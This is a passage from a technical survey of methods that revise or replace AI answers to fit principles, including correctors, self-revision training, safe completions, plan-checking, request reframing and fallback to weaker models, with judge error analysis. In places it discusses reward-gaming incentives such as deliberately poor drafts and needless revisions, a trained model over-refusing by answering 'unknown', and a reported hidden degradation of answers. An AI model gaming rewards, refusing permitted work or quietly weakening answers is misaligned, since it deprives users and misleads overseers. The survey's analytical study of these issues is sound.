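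Sentence-level correction showed its first word in about a tenth of the time Aligner took, and needed 20% less time per token. The corrector can also be smaller, because the drafting model continues from the corrected sentence and writes most of the rest of the answer. On mathematics problems, a sentence-level corrector with 2 billion parameters helped Llama 3 70B about as much as a whole-answer corrector with 70 billion. A sentence-level corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the same model's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and one with 70 billion raised it by 3.6 after fifteen rounds. This is better evidence than Aligner's that a small model can help a much larger one with reasoning, although the gains are modest.

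Sentence-level correction needs many more calls than Aligner, which uses one for the draft and one for the correction. It uses two calls per sentence, or twenty for a ten-sentence answer, and each call has to process the accepted text again unless the software stores its earlier work. The drafting model must also be able to continue from text it did not write, which rules out any service that only returns complete answers.

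Early mistakes are a greater risk here because the corrector never goes back to a sentence it has accepted. In the CV case, suppose it accepts the advice to list an invented freelance job. The drafting model may then suggest a plausible client or a job title. Because the invented job is already in the accepted text, the corrector may treat a suggested title as a harmless detail. Early corrections also affect the rest of the answer. If the corrector had replaced the first sentence with honest advice, the drafting model would have had no false job to elaborate on.

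One of the group's training examples contains an error of this kind. A model has to find the remainder when 1531 in base 12 is divided by 8, and it wrongly converts the number to 2,989. The corrected sentence shows the full sum, which comes to 2,485. Any later step would use whichever number the corrector had accepted. Both numbers happen to leave a remainder of 5, so checking only the final answer would not have caught the error.

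Omissions are also difficult to correct sentence by sentence. If a principle requires every answer about medicine to recommend seeing a doctor, no single sentence breaks it, and the corrector can't detect the omission until the answer is nearly over. Lou and colleagues did not measure how far missed errors spread or how often the method fails on omissions.

Their results on harmful questions depend heavily on when correction stops. They report that in round 7, a corrector with 2 billion parameters improved Llama 2 70B's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, measured by the same wins-minus-losses score. Helpfulness was 76.1% and harmlessness 9.7% in round 3, and by round 10 they were 9.9% and 22.2%. Harmlessness was negative in six of the seven rounds reported before round 7. They attribute the swings to unstable evaluation and the late fall in helpfulness to wordy answers. An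 operator would have to choose the stopping point in advance, so the round 7 scores are probably too optimistic.

The comparison with Aligner on these questions is even weaker. Lou and colleagues give Aligner scores of 21.3% and 7.2%, which are identical to those Ji's group reported for its smallest corrector on HarmfulQA. The sentence-level corrector answered questions from a different set, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

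### Reflect-Reasoning: draft, reflection and answer in one output

In Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues train the answering model to correct its own answers, without a separate corrector. The model writes a draft, chooses KEEP or REVISE based on the principles in its system prompt and, if it revises, adds a critique and a new answer. It does this in one generation, with tags separating the parts. An operator can change the principles by editing the prompt but must be able to train the model, so the method can't be used to repair answers from someone else's closed model.

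QA-LIGN, a related method from 2025, also trains models to revise their first answers. Bell and colleagues say it teaches one fixed set of principles covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wanted their own models to handle principles not seen in training, so they drew a new list for each training request from a pool of 125 and kept another 16 principles for testing. In the supervised stage, each list had 8 to 15 principles. The principles came from people's statements about how AI should behave, and range from "friendly" to detailed rules about sources. Many of the training requests were questions on controversial subjects or attempts to provoke harmful answers, where following the principles takes some thought.

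Training started with supervised examples. The untrained model wrote a draft with the principles in its prompt, and the larger GPT-4.1 supplied the assessment, the decision and, where needed, the critique and revision. The researchers discarded some examples where the decision was KEEP, so that two thirds of those left contained a revision. The model then learned to produce the whole sequence. This taught it the format and some of GPT-4.1's way of criticising, but also that revising is normal.

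In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes four complete outputs for each request, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A judge model compares two pairs of texts for each output. The first pair is the revision and the model's own draft, and the score is +1 if the revision wins, 0 for a tie and −0.3 if it loses. The second pair is the model's draft and a draft from the untrained model, and the score is +1 if the model's draft wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. An output that wins both comparisons gets a bonus of 2. Each of these terms has a weight of 0.2.

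If the reward depended only on whether the revision beat the draft, the model could earn it by writing a bad draft and then fixing it. The comparison with the untrained model removes that advantage, because a deliberately poor draft scores −1, which cancels the +1 for improving it. A draft as good as the untrained model's, followed by a better revision, earns 0.2. The model earns the most, 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, by writing a better draft than the untrained model's and then improving it further.

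Other parts of the reward cover correct formatting, a ranking of the four final answers and the length of the whole output. Outputs of up to 512 tokens receive no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows to a maximum of 0.1, half the reward for a successful revision.

The reward also gives the model a reason to revise too often. Keeping the draft scores 0 on the revision comparison. If a revision wins with probability p and otherwise loses, its expected score is p − 0.3(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about 0.23. On this term alone, revising raises the expected score even if it makes the answer worse three times out of four. For Mistral, the researchers removed the penalty for a failed revision. The ranking of final answers discourages revisions that make the answer worse, but not those that leave it about as good as before.

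### Results on unseen principles

Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training, judged which of two answers better followed the 16 unseen principles. With ties counted as half a win, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons with untrained models that had the principles in their system prompt. They also won most comparisons with untrained models prompted to draft, critique and revise. In a smaller check, human readers also favored the trained models, but by a narrower margin.

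The comparison with prompted reflection is more informative because both sides can correct their drafts. The table gives the trained models' win rates in that comparison. The third column includes only requests where both sides chose to revise, and the last two columns cover professional principles from fields not in the training.

| Model | Unseen principles | Only where both revised | Finance | Medicine |
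|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% ± 5.5 | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% ± 10.7 | 71.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% ± 7.1 | 57.2% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% ± 3.6 | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% ± 3.9 | 80.2% | 85.7% |

When both the trained and prompted versions revised, neither trained Olmo model was clearly better than its prompted counterpart, because both margins of error include 50%. Most of their advantage in the full comparison therefore seems to come from revising more often. The result for the larger Olmo rests on only 70 requests, which may be too few to detect a real gain. Mistral provides the clearest evidence for training. Its prompted version already revised nearly every draft, so the trained version must have won by revising better.

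The trained models beat their system-prompted versions in 63.0 to 90.5% of comparisons in medicine and 51.5 to 82.4% in finance, where Mistral's result was no better than chance. These are good results for principles so far from the training pool. Results in law were worse. Only Tulu clearly beat its system-prompted version with a list of 53 legal principles, and Qwen won 15.8% of comparisons with a shorter list of 12. The legal results should count for less than the others, because the researchers doubt that their judge is reliable on law and human readers preferred the trained model's legal answers.

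When the judge rated each unseen principle separately, training gave all five models a lower violation rate than a system prompt did, by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points. In medicine and finance, only Mistral and Tulu showed a reliable reduction. The judge usually preferred the other three models' answers in those fields, but they did not clearly contain fewer violations, perhaps because there were few to remove. For an operator concerned mainly with serious violations, the case for training in medicine and finance is therefore weaker than the win rates suggest.

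After supervised training alone, Tulu won 64.4% of comparisons with prompted reflection. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 86.9%. When the untrained Tulu replaced a stronger model as the judge during reinforcement learning, the win rate was still 79.7%, so most of the gain from that stage did not depend on a stronger judge. However, the supervised examples came from GPT-4.1, so a small model has not yet learned the whole routine without help.

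### More revisions and longer answers

The trained models revised almost every answer, as expected given their reward. Bell and colleagues report revision rates for four of the five.

| Model | Drafts revised after training | Drafts revised by prompted reflection | Extra length of final answers | Win rate when no longer than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 96.9% | 46.5% | 63% | 45.2% ± 12.1 |
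| Olmo 3.1 32B | not given | not given | 134% | too few cases |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100.0% | 21.0% | 163% | too few cases |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 98.7% | 41% | 73.1% ± 9.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 91.2% | 62.8% | 64% | 75.8% ± 9.7 |

Many of the test requests were provocative, and a critic with a long list of broad principles can nearly always find something to improve. Still, Qwen revised every draft, so skipping the KEEP or REVISE step would not have changed what it did.

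Final answers were on average twice as long as those from prompted reflection, and about 2.4 times as long as those from a system prompt alone. Longer answers have more room to mention each principle, so judges may prefer them. The researchers reply that they told the training judge not to reward length, and that win rates hold up when they compare only answers of similar length. Some extra length is also worthwhile, for example to explain a refusal and suggest an alternative.

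The length check supports this reply for Mistral and Tulu, which won about three quarters of the comparisons in which their answers were no longer than the rival's. The smaller Olmo won no more than half of such comparisons. The check is inconclusive for Qwen and the larger Olmo because only about ten of each model's answers were short enough to include. The question matters most for these two models because their answers had lengthened the most.

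Reflect-Reasoning used an average of 2,148 tokens per request, compared with 3,487 for prompted reflection, because the model reads the request and the principles only once. But it wrote 1,424 tokens, compared with 805 for prompted reflection, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones, so which method costs less depends on how an operator pays for tokens. A plain system prompt needed only 961 tokens in all.

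A test of social bias gives the clearest sign that constant revision can do harm. Each question describes two people and asks which one did something. Half the descriptions give enough information to answer, and for the rest the right answer is "unknown". Bell and colleagues gave one trained model four principles against stereotyping, including one to rely on the context and one to answer "unknown" when the context is insufficient. The model got 97.0% of the "unknown" questions right, compared with 92.4% for the untrained model, but 5.4% of the answerable ones, compared with 48.8%.

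The trained model answered "unknown" to almost everything, even when the description gave the answer. The researchers present the test mainly as evidence that training does not increase bias, and the result supports that. But the model also broke the principle about relying on the context, and it withheld correct answers that it could usually give without principles in its prompt. Without them, its accuracy was 80.0% on questions that the description answered. An operator who only counted biased answers would have missed these failures.

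## Replacing an answer when the request itself is the problem

So far, the job applicant has asked an honest question and the problem has been in the model's draft. Now suppose she asks the model to invent a consulting job, with a client and dates, to cover the fourteen months. If the model writes a convincing one, the draft breaks the honesty rule because it does what she asked.

Editing parts of this answer would not fix it, because the false job is the whole answer, and a more convincing version would make the conflict worse. If the rewriter removes the client's name, the user can make up another, and the rest of the entry is still false. If the rewriter adds a warning about the risks of lying, the entry is still ready to paste. In the earlier case, the false sentence was surrounded by good advice that was worth keeping.

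A replacement therefore needs different content. It can give general information, such as how recruiters tend to view career breaks, without writing the entry. It can serve the request's legitimate purpose, getting an interview despite the gap, by wording a truthful line about those months. Or it can refuse, explain why and offer an alternative. The truthful line is clearly best for the applicant because her purpose is easy to guess. The choice is harder when a request could come from either a hobbyist or someone planning an attack.

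### Safe completions

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its chat models to either comply or refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. When asked for the electrical specifications of a circuit that lights fireworks from a distance, OpenAI's o3 model supplied every figure. When a more suspicious-sounding request asked for the same figures, o3 refused in one sentence, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

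GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent. It explained that detailed instructions could enable harm, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. That response is fairly useful to someone running a licensed display, but much less useful to a student who needed the numbers for a physics exercise.

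Safe completion changes the model's first answer, so no separate rewriter has to repair a draft. But the model still has to decide what to write in place of the dangerous answer, as a rewriter would.

OpenAI also changed its rules on criminal activity. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Now it has to consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. It can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse politely, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

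Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a request together with the written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to learn the policy. The examples teach it to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

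In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goals with a well-explained refusal and a relevant suggestion.

Suppose the complete fireworks answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0. A one-line refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while the answer that points to standards and data sheets might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the dangerous answer's reward would have been 1, almost as high as the refusal's 1.1.

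Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but multiplying the two scores can favor an answer with a small violation if it is helpful enough. For example, an answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the fully compliant answer's 0.6. How often this happens depends on how much the safety model lowers the scores of borderline answers.

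### Safe completions compared with refusal training

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic, but it provides weaker evidence about the method because the models differ in many other ways.

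The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every request four times. Automatic graders marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. They also classified each request as benign, malicious or dual-use (able to serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose).

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
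|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | about the same | small gain | better |
| Dual-use | better | small gain | 9 points better |
| Malicious | about the same | gain of more than 1.0 | 10 points better |

Safety improved most clearly on dual-use requests, as expected, because the method judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive because the graders gave a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information or an explanation of the risk 2. A model could therefore gain a point without helping with the task. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe answers, so each model's average covers a somewhat different set of requests.

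When the safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. Among the unsafe answers to 620 requests related to dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so extra mild errors alone can't explain its lower share of severe ones. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild.

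People who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

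OpenAI ran this whole evaluation itself, using requests from its own service, its own policy defining a safe answer and reviewers it recruited. The human ratings are the best evidence because the reviewers applied their own standards, but the ratings covered only one subject. An outside group would need to repeat the controlled comparison before the size of the gains could be considered settled.

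Safe completion remained part of OpenAI's stated policy after GPT-5. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow instructions except those in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, the Spec is still the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Both documents are older than GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so they can't show whether OpenAI trained that model the same way.

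### Planning an answer and checking the plan

A user can hide the purpose of a harmful request behind an elaborate story, so the harm is often easier to recognise in the answer than in the request. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on this, called ReSA. The model first writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give. It then checks the summary against safety policies and writes either a full answer or a refusal, which is the only part the user sees.

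This method is similar to drafting and judging, but uses a short plan instead of a draft. To teach it, the researchers built about 80,000 examples from harmful and harmless requests, both plain and disguised. For the harmful requests, they used a model without safety training because it would write the bad answer. Another model then explained which policy the planned answer would break.

They trained two small open models this way (ReSA-SFT) and used reinforcement learning for a second version (ReSA-RL). For comparison, they ran the original models with a separate classifier, Llama Guard, which replaces flagged answers with refusals. The safety column averages results on plain harmful requests and seven kinds of disguised ones. The next three columns show how often each model answered harmless requests. XSTest and OKTest check for needless refusals in general, while WJ-Eval uses requests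 that look like attacks but are harmless. The last column is average accuracy in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Safe answers | XSTest | OKTest | WJ-Eval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 99.2% | 61.9% |
| with classifier | 78.1% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 98.8% | 61.6% |
| ReSA-SFT | 90.5% | 97.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| ReSA-RL | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 57.6% |
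| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 99.2% | 78.0% |
| with classifier | 75.8% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 98.8% | 77.7% |
| ReSA-SFT | 89.5% | 96.4% | 88.7% | 98.4% | 75.5% |
| ReSA-RL | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 88.8% | 76.1% |

The safety gains are very large and don't come from refusing everything. Llama Guard scored the answers in this table and also supplied the safety reward for ReSA-RL, which could have inflated that version's scores. Two other evaluators gave it similar scores, so this overlap is unlikely to explain much of its gain.

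After reinforcement learning, Qwen refused 11.2% of the harmless requests in WJ-Eval, up from 0.8% before any ReSA training. Its average score on harmless requests still rose because its scores on the other two tests improved. An operator whose users often write fiction or role-play should look at WJ-Eval separately, since such requests can resemble disguised attacks.

The plan's own contribution is less clear. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method in which the model reasons about the policy before it answers. On two kinds of disguised request, that version gave safe answers 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for ReSA-SFT. The plan seems to help, but most of the improvement over an untrained model probably comes from learning to reason about the policies.

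Before reinforcement learning, the model accurately summarises the answer it plans to give, which lets the check detect harmful ones. ReSA-RL rewards the model for making the summary safe too, so the model learns to stop planning harmful answers. Safety still improved, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise these requests before it finished planning.

The routine adds fairly little running time. On mathematics problems it raised Qwen's time from 58 to 77 seconds, and a variant that skips the check on ordinary requests took 62. On harmful requests the trained model was almost four times as fast as the original, because it refused briefly instead of writing a long harmful answer.

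Those brief refusals are also the method's main weakness. Under the standard template, an unsafe plan leads to a single sentence saying that the answer would violate the model's output policy, with no reason or alternative. If the applicant asked for a false job, for example, she would learn only that her request had been refused.

The exception is self-harm, where a bare refusal could do damage. Cao and colleagues added 524 training examples with supportive answers, then tested the models on 153 requests. Two judge models rated ReSA-SFT's answers better than those of the original model with the classifier in 82 to 83% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Because 524 examples were enough for this subject, an operator could reasonably try the same approach for others.

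### Reframing the request

In another approach, described in *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a sensitive request to keep any legitimate need and remove the harmful content. The model then revises its original answer using both versions of the request. In the applicant's case, the rewritten request might be "How can I present a fourteen-month career break well?"

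The rewriting follows eleven guidelines that draw on moral philosophy. The main one comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Under further guidelines, a restriction should be the smallest that prevents the harm, and the model should respect a user's informed choices about their own life. GPT-5.4 turned the guidelines into more specific rules for five categories of harm.

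After the model writes its new answers, a judge keeps only those that are more helpful than the originals. The researchers then train the model on these answers, each paired with the original request, so it can write the better answer without the intermediate steps.

They tested seven open models on two collections of sensitive requests. After training, the judge found Llama 3.1 8B's answers more helpful than its original ones in 89.7% of cases and less helpful in 9.1%. Training the same model on answers from a much larger one gave slightly worse results, with 83.4% more helpful and 16.3% less helpful. Neither of the two Mistral models improved. Even before training, the smaller one mostly repeated its original answers instead of using the new request.

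The benefit depended heavily on how harmful the request was. These are averages across all seven models before training, on one of the two collections:

| Request | New answer more helpful | New answer less helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 31.9% | 32.0% |
| Mildly sensitive | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Moderately harmful | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Highly harmful | 63.4% | 21.4% |

Reframing did not improve answers to benign requests and slightly worsened answers to mildly sensitive ones, which the models already handled adequately. The models had usually refused highly harmful requests, so almost any relevant information counted as an improvement. Operators should therefore reframe only when a check has found a serious conflict.

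The added help did not seem to make the answers more dangerous. The judge nearly always rated the new answer and the original as equally harmless, and Llama Guard classified 91.5 to 100% of the new answers as safe, depending on the model and test.

The evidence on helpfulness is weaker because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. In a sample of 50 comparisons, it agreed with the majority of human raters about helpfulness 75.5% of the time. Two other judge models, which were not used in training, also preferred the new answers.

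### Answering a question the user did not ask

A reframed request rests on a guess about what the user wants. Manoranjan and colleagues tell the model to assume benign intent but not to invent any, which is difficult when the request contains no sign of a purpose. Someone who asks for a private address may have no legitimate need that a general answer could meet. The researchers found that SHARD usually refused such requests, as the original model did.

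Their tests suggest that the reframed request should not replace the original one. When they left out the step that revises the original answer, presumably leaving the model to answer only the reframed request, the results on one collection were much worse than the original answers. Qwen 3.5 27B won 20.9% of comparisons and lost 76.0%, whereas with the full method it won 68.9% and lost 4.5%. Leaving out the reframed request instead made little difference on that collection, with 70.3% wins and 1.7% losses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from revising the answer with the original request in view, which an ordinary rewriter can also do.

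The judge may also miss some of what the user loses. It is instructed to choose the answer that better serves the user's underlying need, but it can only guess what that need is. Suppose a toxicologist asks for a precise dose and gets a readable page about poison safety. The judge could rate that page above a refusal, even though a refusal would at least make clear that she has to look elsewhere.

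The simplest protection is to tell the user about the change. If a job applicant asks for a false job to cover a break in her work history, the model can say that it won't invent one and offer a truthful line about the break. She can then accept or explain what she needs. Without the refusal, she might think the model had misunderstood her and ask again. Asking about her purpose would be better still if the answer depends on it, but a stated purpose is easy to fake, so it should count for little when the information is truly dangerous.

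### Refusals with reasons and alternatives

When a request leaves nothing to reframe, the system has to refuse. Reflect-Reasoning training changed how models refused but not how often. Bell and colleagues counted refusals from all five of their models across all their test sets.

| Method | Refusals | Blunt | With a reason based on a principle | With an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the system prompt | 3,224 | 18.1% | 80.6% | 66.4% |
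| Prompted reflection | 3,175 | 14.3% | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Reflect-Reasoning | 3,179 | 7.5% | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The largest change was in how often refusals offered an alternative. About a third lacked one before training, and fewer than a tenth did afterwards. Prompting the model to reflect produced only a small part of this improvement, so it seems to come from the training and not just from giving the model a second chance.

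These figures measure whether a refusal contained an alternative, not how useful it was. An offer to "help with something else" is much less useful than a sentence the applicant could put in her CV. Still, a user who gets a reason can dispute it, which matters when the refusal was a mistake.

### Handing the request to another model

A system can also keep the request as it is and change the model that answers. Anthropic does this with its most capable public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag a request, the app runs it again on a less capable Opus model. Flagged biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8.

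The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to enable fallback themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they receive a refusal, usually with the category that triggered it. They can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one by category. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. Fallback applies only when a classifier blocks the request, so no other model takes over if the model itself declines in its answer.

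A classifier can also flag an answer partway through writing. If the text is already on the user's screen, the fallback model continues from there. Otherwise it starts again without seeing the partial answer. Continuing avoids a visible restart, but it has the same risk as sentence-by-sentence correction, since the second model has to build on text it didn't write.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagged questions go to Opus 5 because it knows less that could help someone build a biological weapon. Opus 5 can therefore attempt a full answer with less risk. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. It also let Anthropic launch Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026 the company narrowed the classifier and reported about 85%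 fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's original policy for requests about developing advanced language models was to make Fable's answers less effective without telling users. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reported in June 2026 that the company had apologised after an outcry and would instead send these requests to Opus 4.8, visibly to the user. A hidden limit is worse than an unannounced reframing, because the user gets what looks like the model's best attempt and has no reason to seek help elsewhere.

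Switching to a weaker model works only when the danger comes from expertise the weaker model lacks. Inventing a consulting job takes no rare expertise, so a weaker model could do it just as well, and the system still has to change the answer to the applicant's request.

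## The judge that decides when to rewrite and what to accept

A judge can fail by passing a bad draft, which then reaches the user, or by flagging a good one, which the rewriter may make worse. Most drafts from a decent model are acceptable, so needless rewrites can easily outnumber missed violations.

### What different judges give the rewriter

*Reflect* has the model score its draft on each principle. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family, and the draft lists licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows. The model gives the draft 2 out of 5 for considering all cultural perspectives, 3 for asking clarifying questions, and 4 each for staying within its role and being concise. Only the 2 falls below the threshold, so the revision adds sentences about how communities differ in their attitudes to guns.

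The rewriter learns from these scores which principle failed and roughly how badly, but not which sentence is at fault. The scores also let the operator adjust the threshold. A one-point difference can matter a lot, though. The principle on clarifying questions scored 3 and passed, even though this user would probably have gained more from being asked where they live than from a remark about cultural attitudes.

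VIVALDI's judge gives the rewriter a direction for each mismatched value (add, soften or reverse it) but no measure of how serious the mismatch is.

Rakshit and colleagues tell this judge to leave out a value unless it is at least 80% certain that the value drives the advice. That rule is sensible for measurement, but it can cause more rewriting. If the judge overlooks a value that the target includes, the system records it as missing and instructs the rewriter to add it.

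Reflect-Reasoning replaces the scores with a keep-or-revise decision and a short explanation, because Bell and colleagues found scores inefficient and hard to calibrate in a model that does all its reasoning in one output. In one of their examples, the draft is a refusal to help promote separatist activities. According to the assessment, the refusal is right but offers no lawful alternative. That explanation is more useful to a rewriter than a score of 2 would be. The revision suggests community forums, educational campaigns and taking part in democratic processes.

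However, the operator loses some control, with no threshold to adjust and, as the group acknowledges, no explicit way to give one principle priority over another. Models also seem to make the decision differently. With the same prompts, Qwen revised about a fifth of its drafts and Mistral nearly all. Mistral's drafts may have been worse, but part of the difference probably comes from how readily each model outputs REVISE.

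A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one or call a tie. This works for deciding whether to accept a rewrite, but not for deciding whether to rewrite, because at that stage there is only one answer. The better answer may still be unacceptable. A judge might rate telling the CV applicant to "describe the period as consulting" as slightly more honest than the draft, but she would still be lying if she followed that advice. A system should accept a replacement only if it beats the draft and passes the honesty check on its own.

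### How many rewrites are unnecessary

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 20 of them violate a value. The judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good drafts. It flags 18 bad drafts and 49 good ones, so 73% of the 67 rewrites are of drafts that were already acceptable.

In general, let v be the share of drafts with a violation, s the share of violations the judge catches, and f the share of good drafts it wrongly flags. The share of rewrites that are unnecessary is

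f(1 − v) ÷ [sv + f(1 − v)]

The result depends heavily on v. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts contained a violation, the same judge would flag 180 bad drafts and 40 good ones, so only 18% of rewrites would be unnecessary. A judge that works well on a demanding new constitution may therefore cause mostly unnecessary rewrites when applied to rules the model already follows.

When one low score is enough to trigger a rewrite, as in *Reflect*, longer constitutions lead to more unnecessary rewrites. If the judge wrongly flags each principle 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a good draft checked against twelve principles has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. At 5% per principle, the chance is 46%. Real errors are likely to overlap, which would lower these figures, but doubling the number of principles should still increase unnecessary rewrites.

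Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below shows the judge from the example, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for a more lenient and a stricter setting.

| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | Good drafts rewritten | Share of rewrites that are unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 42% |
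| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 89% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting catches four more violations and rewrites 39 more good drafts. The strict setting catches only one more violation and rewrites another 98 good drafts.

Which setting is best depends on what the mistakes cost. Let B be the benefit of fixing a violation, C the harm of rewriting a good draft, and p the probability that a particular draft contains a violation. A rewrite is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

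p > C ÷ (B + C)

If fixing a violation is worth 20 times the harm of an unnecessary rewrite, the system should rewrite any draft with more than about a 5% chance of a violation. The middle setting is then the best of the three. For dangerous medical advice, the ratio might be in the hundreds, which would justify the strict setting even though most of its rewrites are unnecessary. For a rule about friendly tone, the lenient setting is probably enough.

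The operator can also reduce C. A corrector like Aligner can copy a good draft unchanged, so a false alarm may do no harm. A rewriter prompted to find weaknesses and then revise is much less likely to leave a good draft alone. Explicitly allowing it to return the draft unchanged takes almost no effort and seems worth trying.

### How far judges agree with people

To use these formulas, an operator needs to know how often the judge is wrong, which for stated values is usually measured against human judgement. The main 2026 results combine both kinds of mistake in a single measure of agreement, so they don't give s and f directly.

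A percentage of agreement can also mislead, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each call 10% of answers violations, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.17. If each called 40% of answers violations, chance agreement would be 52%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.69.

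The table shows agreement in the three studies. Within each row, the figures for people and the judge use the same scale, but the scales differ between studies.

| Study and material | What the raters judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIVALDI | Presence and stance of ten values | κ ≈ 0.62 | κ ≈ 0.81 |
| *Reflect*, 12 principles | Violation or not | 81% | 80% |
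| *Reflect*, 10 principles | Violation or not | 89% | 85% |
| Reflect-Reasoning, unseen principles | Better of two answers, or tie | 78.9% | 70.7% |
| Reflect-Reasoning, finance | Better of two answers, or tie | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Reflect-Reasoning, medicine | Better of two answers, or tie | 73.0% | 73.0% |

VIVALDI's judge is clearly less reliable than a second person would be. If chance agreement on these labels were 50%, which is only a guess, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that the judge and people agreed on 81% of labels. The rewriter would then have to repair some faults that the judge found but people did not.

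Rakshit and colleagues also adjusted the judge's definitions after comparing its labels with people's, so agreement might be lower on material from another source. Their account of the test is also inconsistent. They give the sample as 240 texts in the main text but 160 in the appendix, and they report the two human raters' agreement on whether a value is present as both 0.75 and 0.81.

The target labels also vary with the wording of the prompt that asks a model which values to encourage. When the group reworded this prompt, about 8% of labels differed from the most common answer, or nearly one of the ten value labels per request. Whether an answer needs repair can therefore depend on how the prompt is worded.

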